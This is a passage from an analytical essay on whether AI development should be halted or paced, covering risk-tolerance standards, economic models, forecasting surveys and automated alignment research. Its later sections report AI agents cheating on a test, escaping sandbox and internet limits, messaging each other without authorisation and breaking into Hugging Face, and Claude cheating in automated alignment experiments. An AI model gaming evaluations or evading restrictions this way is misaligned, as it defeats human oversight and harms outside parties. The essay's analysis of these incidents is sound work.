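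Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of justification on people who call for extraordinary government measures. Both rules are reasonable, because we normally expect a government to explain why it wants to stop people doing something, and we expect a company to show that its reactor or medicine is safe before it exposes anyone to it. An AI developer resembles the maker of any useful tool when the risk is that criminals might misuse its model, but it is more like the reactor's operator when the risk is that it might lose control of its own system.

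But neither rule specifies how much proof is enough. Nobody can prove that a new technology carries no risk of catastrophe, so demanding certainty would prohibit frontier development forever. Bengio doesn't demand certainty in practice. If everyone could coordinate perfectly, he says, the world could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI. Since they can't, he asks for much more safety research, stronger regulation and international treaties, all of which a supporter of pacing could accept.

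A separate objection is that the people at risk haven't consented. Someone who is free to bet their own savings at bad odds still shouldn't bet a neighbour's without permission, even at good odds. Bengio describes the danger from AI as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from causing it. His examples are fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused terrible side effects. The gamble may make sense for a company, which gets much of the profit and bears little of the risk. The objection also applies to Soares's bridge, because the commuters never agreed to test it.

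Some people object on these grounds even to attempts to build safe AI. In an interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said Yudkowsky had once wanted his own team at MIRI to build a powerful AI and use it to change the course of history. She called this plan a coup. Shapira thought that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer, and that his proposed system took humanity's wishes into account. Elmore's complaint doesn't depend on the size of the risk, since it would apply even if the system had been perfectly safe.

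A common reply is that nobody asks every resident before opening an airport or a chemical plant. Elected governments decide for residents, who can vote those governments out. This answers the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't help much when the danger is global, because American voters can't consent for people in Brazil or Kenya. Dying patients who have to wait for a cure wouldn't have consented to a halt either. Most people think it is worse to risk lives than to withhold a possible treatment, but that view is harder to defend if the risk is very small and the treatment would save millions.

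### What regulators tolerate

Societies already limit how much danger anyone may impose on the public. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal for people who live near a nuclear plant. Their chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their chance of dying in any other accident, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets more general limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 for the public and above 1 in 1,000 for workers. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

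Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour instead of per year. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Its guidance assumes about a hundred such types, so their combined chance is about 1 in 10 million per hour. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year would then face a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000.

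A 1% chance that AI kills everyone over the next ten years gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by it each year.

| Danger | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| US goal for prompt deaths near a nuclear plant | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| British threshold for a broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US airliner system failures, 100 hours of flying | 1 in 100,000 |
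| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI, if the risk is 1% over ten years | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI, if the risk is 5% over ten years | 1 in 200 |

An estimate of 1% over ten years is ten times the British limit for risk to the public and 2,000 times the American nuclear goal. It would have to be below 0.1% for the decade to meet the British limit. AI compares even worse if regulators consider how many people would die at once. The Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a single site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. An AI catastrophe with a 1% chance over ten years would be five times as likely as that and would kill eight billion people.

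People with the moderate-risk view can reply that safety standards weigh benefits too. The British limit for the public applies to people who bear a risk for the good of society. Even when the risk is below that limit, companies must keep making their sites safer until the expense is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Regulators therefore consider the cost of safety, though they lean heavily towards caution. Societies also accept greater risks when the benefits are large. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500, which is slightly above the British limit, but hardly anyone wants to ban cars.

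AI might also save more lives than it endangers. About 1 in 130 people die each year. If AI reduced that rate by more than 13%, it would more than offset an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A nuclear plant has no similar benefit for its neighbours. But regulators don't usually let a company offset deaths it might cause against lives it hopes to save later. A drug company has to show that a drug works before it can claim the benefit, and it tests the drug on volunteers.

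The figures also aren't equally reliable. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by studying how often pumps and valves fail, while the 1% for AI is a guess. The true risk from AI could be far lower, but a regulator wouldn't treat an operator's ignorance of the chance of a meltdown as a reason to license a reactor.

These standards also mostly govern the use of a technology. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't stop engineers from designing new aircraft, and it allows test flights before it certifies them. The same approach to AI would require strong evidence of safety before each release, which is closer to pacing than to a halt. It would support a halt if training and testing a model were themselves dangerous to the public, as they were when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. An aircraft manufacturer whose test flights repeatedly damaged other people's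 property would probably have to stop flying for a while.

### How much danger extra income is worth

The claim that delay does little harm by comparison depends on how much good AI would do. Most opponents of a halt expect large gains in prosperity, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses a simple model to work out how much risk such gains are worth. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year that people run it carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run it, and if people survive, they keep the higher income forever.

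The answer depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's income. Jones starts from the $10 million value of a life. Spread over 40 remaining years, this comes to about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes. Running AI for another year is worthwhile while

g > δ × v

where g is the extra growth, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With g at 10%, δ at 1% and v at 6, the gain is 10% and the loss is 6%, so people should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off. They show how a fairly small disagreement about danger can reverse the answer.

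As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. They should stop once v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The average American's well-being today is then 6 in Jones's units. Doubling their income raises it to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of money could raise it above 7.

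The result depends heavily on γ. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ at 1, people should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years.

In this model, an extra dollar is worth more to poor people, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble than rich people. That is awkward for campaigners in rich countries who would halt development for everyone. It is equally awkward for executives, who are among those who least need more money and so should be among the least willing to gamble.

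Jones then considers a single decision between using AI, with one immediate risk of extinction, and never using it. Without AI, people live 100 years on average and income grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Infinite income" means that AI immediately makes everyone as rich as they could want to be.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years | Infinite income and lifespans of 200 years |
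|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Economists mostly use values of γ above 1. If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a 10% chance of extinction, and ordinary rapid growth isn't worth 5%. Accepting a 10% risk for prosperity alone therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks extra money loses its value slowly. Longer lives change this completely, because extra years don't lose their value as fast as extra money does. This agrees with Bostrom's finding that the case for hurrying depends on life extension.

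Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, to 3.1% when γ is 2 and income is infinite. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Every later generation would live longer too, and the population would be larger, which raises the total because Jones adds up everyone's well-being. Few people who worry about future generations would accept a 91% chance that there won't be any, so this result is a stronger reason to doubt the method than to take the risk.

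Jones also acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's simplest one, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse should therefore be more cautious. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who use the same kind of formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), warn that hardly anyone has applied it to extinction before and that readers should treat the results with caution.

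The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to it in a forum post, *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best for some values.

Jones's assumptions also imply how much risk a one-year halt would have to remove to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 1% and AI would bring 10% growth but no medical advances. The halt would have to remove about 0.7 percentage points of the risk if γ is 1, and a little under 0.2 points if γ is 2. If AI would also double lifespans, the figure for a γ of 2 rises to about 0.6 points. So a short delay is much harder to justify if AI would cure the diseases that kill most people than if its main benefit is wealth.

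### Spending money instead of stopping

Even if the expected loss is very large, the best response may be to spend heavily on safety and keep developing AI. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is still 8.3% of GDP a year. These figures count only people alive today.

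Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the other important inputs over similarly wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third, it was mostly zero, because the danger was small and money did little to reduce it. With his starting assumptions but a risk of only 0.1%, for example, the best amount is zero. Someone with a very low estimate of the risk can therefore reject even the spending without being careless about human life.

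Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. It is hard to see how safety researchers could use that much soon, and Jones's model doesn't account for whether there are enough of them. Money also can't speed up everything. If researchers have to watch a system's behaviour for a year before they can trust it, doubling their budget won't give them the answer in six months, but a pause could give them the time they need.

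Someone who accepts Jones's numbers therefore can't dismiss a 1% risk as too small to matter, but they don't have to support a halt either. In his main example, society spends more than a year and a half of GDP to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. Under his growth assumptions with γ at 2, a one-year halt that cut the risk by the same amount would be worthwhile if AI brought only wealth, but not if it also doubled lifespans.

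## How likely catastrophe is

Jones chose his 1% to illustrate a method. Estimates of the real chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because people are estimating different things. Some estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, while others include disasters that most of humanity would survive. The estimates may cover the next ten years, run to 2100 or have no end date.

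In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, with no end date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. An estimate of 50% is more newsworthy than one of 0.5%, so individuals' published estimates are a poor guide to what informed people generally think. Finding that out requires asking a whole group the same question.

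### The main surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute wanted both good forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction they correctly predicted, so on questions about the distant future the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

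Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the experts and superforecasters did not converge in most categories of risk, despite the organizers' hopes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. The chance of AI killing a few million people or more must be at least as high, but these figures don't include it.

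In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Others answered the same question about the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

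Those answers are inconsistent, because disasters from loss of control are only some of the disasters AI might cause. AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But adding a few words about how the disaster would happen seems to have doubled the median, so a difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey means very little.

Whether you use the median or the average matters more. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised the average on the general question to 16%. The average is the better measure if you think each researcher is equally likely to be right, and the median is better if you suspect that the extreme answers are careless. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted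 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026. In November, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among researchers AI Impacts had surveyed was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. A median of 10% would match the 2023 answer on loss of control, but that question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it doesn't show that the median researcher saw a 10% chance of everyone dying. MIRI wants a ban, so Scher's summary deserves as much caution as reassurance from a chip executive.

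| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
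| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No date | 10% |

The forecasts' end dates can hide how much people disagree. Spread evenly over 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Hubinger's estimate is at least 1 in 100 a year. The risk surely isn't spread evenly, since it should be much lower before very capable systems exist. Still, the superforecasters' figure would fall within the British limit for risks to the public, while the experts' and Hubinger's would exceed it.

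Extinction would also be very hard to cause. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, of ways AI could kill everyone. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few operable warheads, though it has enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. RAND considered extinction plausible if AI could secretly produce extremely potent greenhouse gases on a massive scale. The essay questions why an AI that could commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. It argues that people should judge AI by the risk of catastrophe instead of extinction. By that standard, the relevant superforecaster estimate is the 2.1% chance of catastrophe rather than the 0.38% chance of extinction.

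### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller, longer follow-up with 22 participants. Half were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were concerned that it might. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts on AI or its risks. The two groups took part in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports the results.

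Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Field's survey had suggested that the least worried experts didn't know the arguments, but that can't explain a gap that remained after eight weeks of discussing them.

One of the most useful short-term questions both sides came up with was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides by about one percentage point out of twenty, so about 95% of the disagreement would probably remain.

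The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered a broader set of outcomes as well as a longer period, but the groups clearly disagreed about timing. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

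If the sceptics are right about that date, a halt now would come centuries too early to do much good. Their low estimate for this century depends partly on a prediction that AI will advance slowly, which others can check long before 2100.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

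The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters and experts how well AI would score on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts). It had also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

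| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is partly excusable, because participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But anyone making predictions for 2100 also has to make them before some important products are released.

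The experts gave each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so together they count for little more than one observation. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022, and then saw one result that the experts had considered three times as likely as the superforecasters had, would now give the experts three quarters of the weight. That reader's estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise only from about 1.7% to about 2.3%.

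Even this holds only if people who predict test scores well also predict disasters well. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The correction is larger for someone whose low estimate depends on slow progress. A forecaster might see a 20% chance that AI will be capable of killing everyone by 2100, and a 2% chance that it would do so if it could. The product is 0.4%, close to the median superforecaster's answer. If recent progress persuades the forecaster that the 20% should have been 90%, the product rises to 1.8%. It can't exceed 2% unless they also change their mind about what such a system would do, and a high score in mathematics isn't direct evidence about that.

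Faster progress could also raise the 2% estimate, because safety researchers would have less time. But AI has become far more capable than the superforecasters expected, and no catastrophe has followed. A sceptic can fairly count that as evidence for an estimate of 2% or lower.

For a 2025 study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting lab experiments. Most thought AI would not reach that level for at least five years. But SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 model that year and found that it already had.

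These experts had, by their own reckoning, put the risk at a fifth of what it should have been, because they hadn't realized how good AI already was. They also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping such models closed and well guarded would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Their answers support the claim that low estimates can be badly out of date, but also the case for building defences rather than stopping development.

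The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts it regularly asks to forecast what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. Most of the questions resolve within years rather than decades, so outsiders will be able to score the panel's forecasts while its members are still making new ones.

### The case against the numbers

Many sceptics think nobody should quote a probability of extinction. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, names misinformation and AI agents with access to bank accounts as serious risks. But she doesn't find extinction credible and asks why the debate is "not anchored to the evidence". In KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?*, Stuart Geiger, who studies data ethics at the University of California, San Diego, says that anyone who puts a number on the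 chance of extinction may be telling a science fiction story. He won't call extinction impossible, but he is more concerned about authoritarians who use AI to exploit people, and about a nuclear plant operator who holds a phone up to the control panel and asks a chatbot what is going on.

Their doubts are about extinction, and neither denies that AI is dangerous. Someone could agree with both and still expect AI to help cause a disaster that kills millions.

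Narayanan and Kapoor make the simplest objection, which is that forecasters have no record of similar events, or base rate, to work from. The length of human history strengthens this objection. People have been around for about 300,000 years, and if they had faced even a 1% chance of extinction each century, the odds of surviving that long would be less than one in a trillion. The ordinary risk must therefore be tiny, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for strong evidence before accepting a much higher estimate.

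But those 300,000 years contained no machines that could outthink people, so they are mostly evidence about the risk from volcanoes, asteroids and disease. A different comparison, such as the fate of other large animals after humans arrived, could give a very high base rate. AI differs from both cases in obvious ways, and the estimate depends largely on which one is used.

Forecasts also get worse as they reach further ahead. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that in a field moving this fast, the unknowns multiply until planning around a long-range prediction becomes impractical. It recommends working on already documented harms, such as the use of facial recognition to track people. Its argument about unknowns applies more to a forecast for 2100 than to Hubinger's, which covers only the next decade.

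Another objection is that stories of AI catastrophe depend on many assumptions, all of which must be true. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one such story into six steps, estimated the chance of each by 2070 assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
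| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six chances is about 5%. Most of the steps look more likely than not, which is why a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. But the product is very sensitive to the individual estimates. It would be 26% if each chance were 80%, and under 2% if each were 50%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

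Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a danger look too small. If there are several routes to disaster, an estimate for one route leaves out the others, whose chances have to be added. People may also forget that the chance of each step should assume the previous ones have happened. If AI systems are seeking power harmfully and nobody has stopped them, they are more likely to succeed. The same method can also make safety look unlikely, if one lists everything that must go right for people to stay safe and multiplies those chances.

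Hooker instead criticizes past alarms, recalling that Altman thought GPT-2, a 2019 model, was too dangerous to release. She says this now seems quaint. People who worry about AI have therefore overestimated the danger from particular models, just as the superforecasters underestimated progress. However, OpenAI's caution had little downside, and the company released the full model within the year.

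### Risk assessment in the engineering sense

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute used to work on safety at OpenAI and is an expert on systems such as nuclear plants and energy grids. In a panel of experts for WIRED, she said that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment (Mediafax, *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*).

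An engineer assessing a reactor first defines the plant and how its operators will use it, then traces each way it could fail back to pumps, valves and other parts with recorded failure rates. The survey respondents instead gave their judgment, often about a machine that doesn't exist, and had no such failure rates to check it against.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vague ones of their own, and use talk of existential risk and an arms race to justify the change. In the podcast episode *Computer Says Kill*, Khlaaf also treats scores on the companies' "safety benchmarks" as close to worthless.

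Khlaaf's criticism applies to low estimates too. Neither the superforecasters' 0.38% nor Irving's 50% is an engineering assessment. She does not infer that AI is safe, and she warns that using these models to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

Proper assessments can also mislead when a technology is young. In 1975 a large American study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. Engineers have since improved their estimates with decades of operating records, which nobody has for superintelligence.

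People who want stronger caution reply that a lack of evidence of danger suggests safety only if researchers have been able to look for the danger. Researchers can't yet test systems far more capable than today's, so the lack of evidence that such systems would be dangerous is almost no reason to think they would be safe.

Tests of existing models have a similar weakness. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that evaluators found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model behaves well when it recognizes a test and badly otherwise. If it recognizes half of its tests, one passed test lowers the estimated chance of danger only to about 2.6%. If it recognizes all of them, the estimate should stay at 5% however many tests it passes.

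An essay in UnHerd argues that the right response to disagreement among experts is uncertainty, and that this uncertainty ought to be frightening. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take it seriously. The essay compares this with 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine. Uncertainty rules out confidence that the danger is zero, but it is compatible with an estimate of either 1% or 30%, and Jones's calculations lead to very different recommendations for those two figures.

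### What would change people's minds

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would worry more if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The Breakthrough Journal essay says that every prominent incident so far has involved models in training, in settings designed to probe their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. A released model that did serious damage against its users' wishes, with its safeguards on, would count against the essay's argument. Kapoor told WIRED that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage in computer security in the next few years. If that advantage lasted, it would weaken his case for resilience.

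Concerned forecasters should become less worried if progress stalls, or if very capable systems do years of unsupervised work without anyone losing control of them. A reliable way to tell how a model would behave when it detects no monitoring would reassure them even more, because good behaviour in tests would then be evidence of good behaviour outside them.

Forecasters can't consistently treat every possible result as confirmation. A concerned forecaster might put the risk at 20%, see a 60% chance that evaluators will report a self-copying system by 2030, and plan to raise the estimate to 26% if they do. To be consistent, that forecaster must lower the estimate to 11% if 2030 arrives without such a report. A sceptic might go from 0.12% to 1% on the same report, a much larger proportional change, but the two would end up further apart in percentage points than they started.

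## Whether dangers can be found and fixed in time

Every forecast of an AI catastrophe includes a guess about how well developers will fix their systems' faults. Someone who expects them to catch each serious fault while it is still fairly harmless can think a catastrophe unlikely, however capable AI becomes. That person also has little reason to want a halt, because developers find faults by building and testing systems.

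### Learning by building

Engineers made flying safe in much this way. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. This showed that ordinary flights had been wearing out the cabin. Other manufacturers learned from this, and jets became extremely safe. Drug companies also look for faults early, by trying a new medicine on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients.

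Nobody in 1925 could have found the fault in the Comet airliner. Yann LeCun made a similar comparison in 2024 to mock the idea that people urgently needed to control AI much smarter than themselves. He likened this to urgently wanting, in 1925, to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound, before anyone had invented the jet engine.

A fault such as lying to users may appear first in a model too weak to do much damage. Developers have a commercial reason to fix it, since few customers will pay for an agent that misreports its own work. They also learn most from models they can test, so a halt could slow safety research.

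Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, calls AI roughly a normal science, dangerous like physics and biology, though perhaps more so. Anyone can now get a computer to understand what they mean by an instruction, which nobody could do ten years ago. Gyges also points out that training takes too much electricity and computing power for a runaway system to start in somebody's basement. Only about five companies do frontier research, so there are few places to watch.

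Gyges draws on older arguments, including *AI is easy to control* (2023), in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that even superhuman AI would remain much more controllable than people. Developers can read and change every number in a model, run it in thousands of invented situations and retrain it, which no employer can do to an employee. Belrose and Pope added that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, and developers have since begun to use AI this way. But reading every number in a model hasn't let developers understand it fully, and they still depend heavily on watching what it does and reading the reasoning it writes down.

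Beren Millidge thinks ordinary research has a good chance of aligning agents like today's within ten years. He doesn't expect any single fix to last through recursive self-improvement, so developers would have to keep measuring and adjusting, as a thermostat does. This is a realistic picture of engineering, but it only works if the measurements are accurate, and developers may not have ten years.

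Dean Ball thinks "moderate prudence" will probably be enough, but by that he means a collective effort by whole organizations and large numbers of clever people, which he considers more powerful than many ancient armies. He also told 80,000 Hours that he doubts an AI system seeking power would use force, since the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses. He was talking about AI of roughly human ability, and said that anything smarter is very hard to model. If he is right, a violent takeover is less likely, but a system that gained power through trade would also be harder to notice.

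thezvi agrees that modest prudence would put people in a strong position if AI turns out as Ball expects. If it becomes far more capable than that, he thinks people will need an extraordinary effort. He also thinks the industry isn't managing even the modest one.

### AI that repairs AI

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published an experiment close to what Belrose and Pope had in mind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in other models, mostly one at a time. The faults included deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief.

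For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read published research, devised a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, checked the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again. Claude never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

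Anthropic reports that Claude reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on each. The best methods also worked on a test that Claude didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude needed several different tests to achieve this, because when it practised on only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the humans tackled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Claude, because they took the best of its roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. But Claude cost about $4 an hour, and the humans cost $150. Developers who can afford thousands of attempts may find a good method even if most attempts are poor.

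A second experiment is closer to the problem of controlling a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training.

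These results are impressive, but they cover faults that people had already identified and could measure. Claude had no test score to improve when a fault was too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower. At three days per attempt, five copies working in parallel would take three months to make 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

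Claude also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Another copy of Claude, acting as a monitor, caught these cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers are more dangerous on questions where people can't easily judge the answer.

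### Seven weeks of warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how developers handled a fault they weren't looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a very difficult hacking test. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every question. They then attacked Hugging Face, largely because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating.

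The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first unauthorized message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages, but they let the test continue |
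| 5 July | Security staff open an investigation after the agents' activity causes an outage, and later allow tests to resume |
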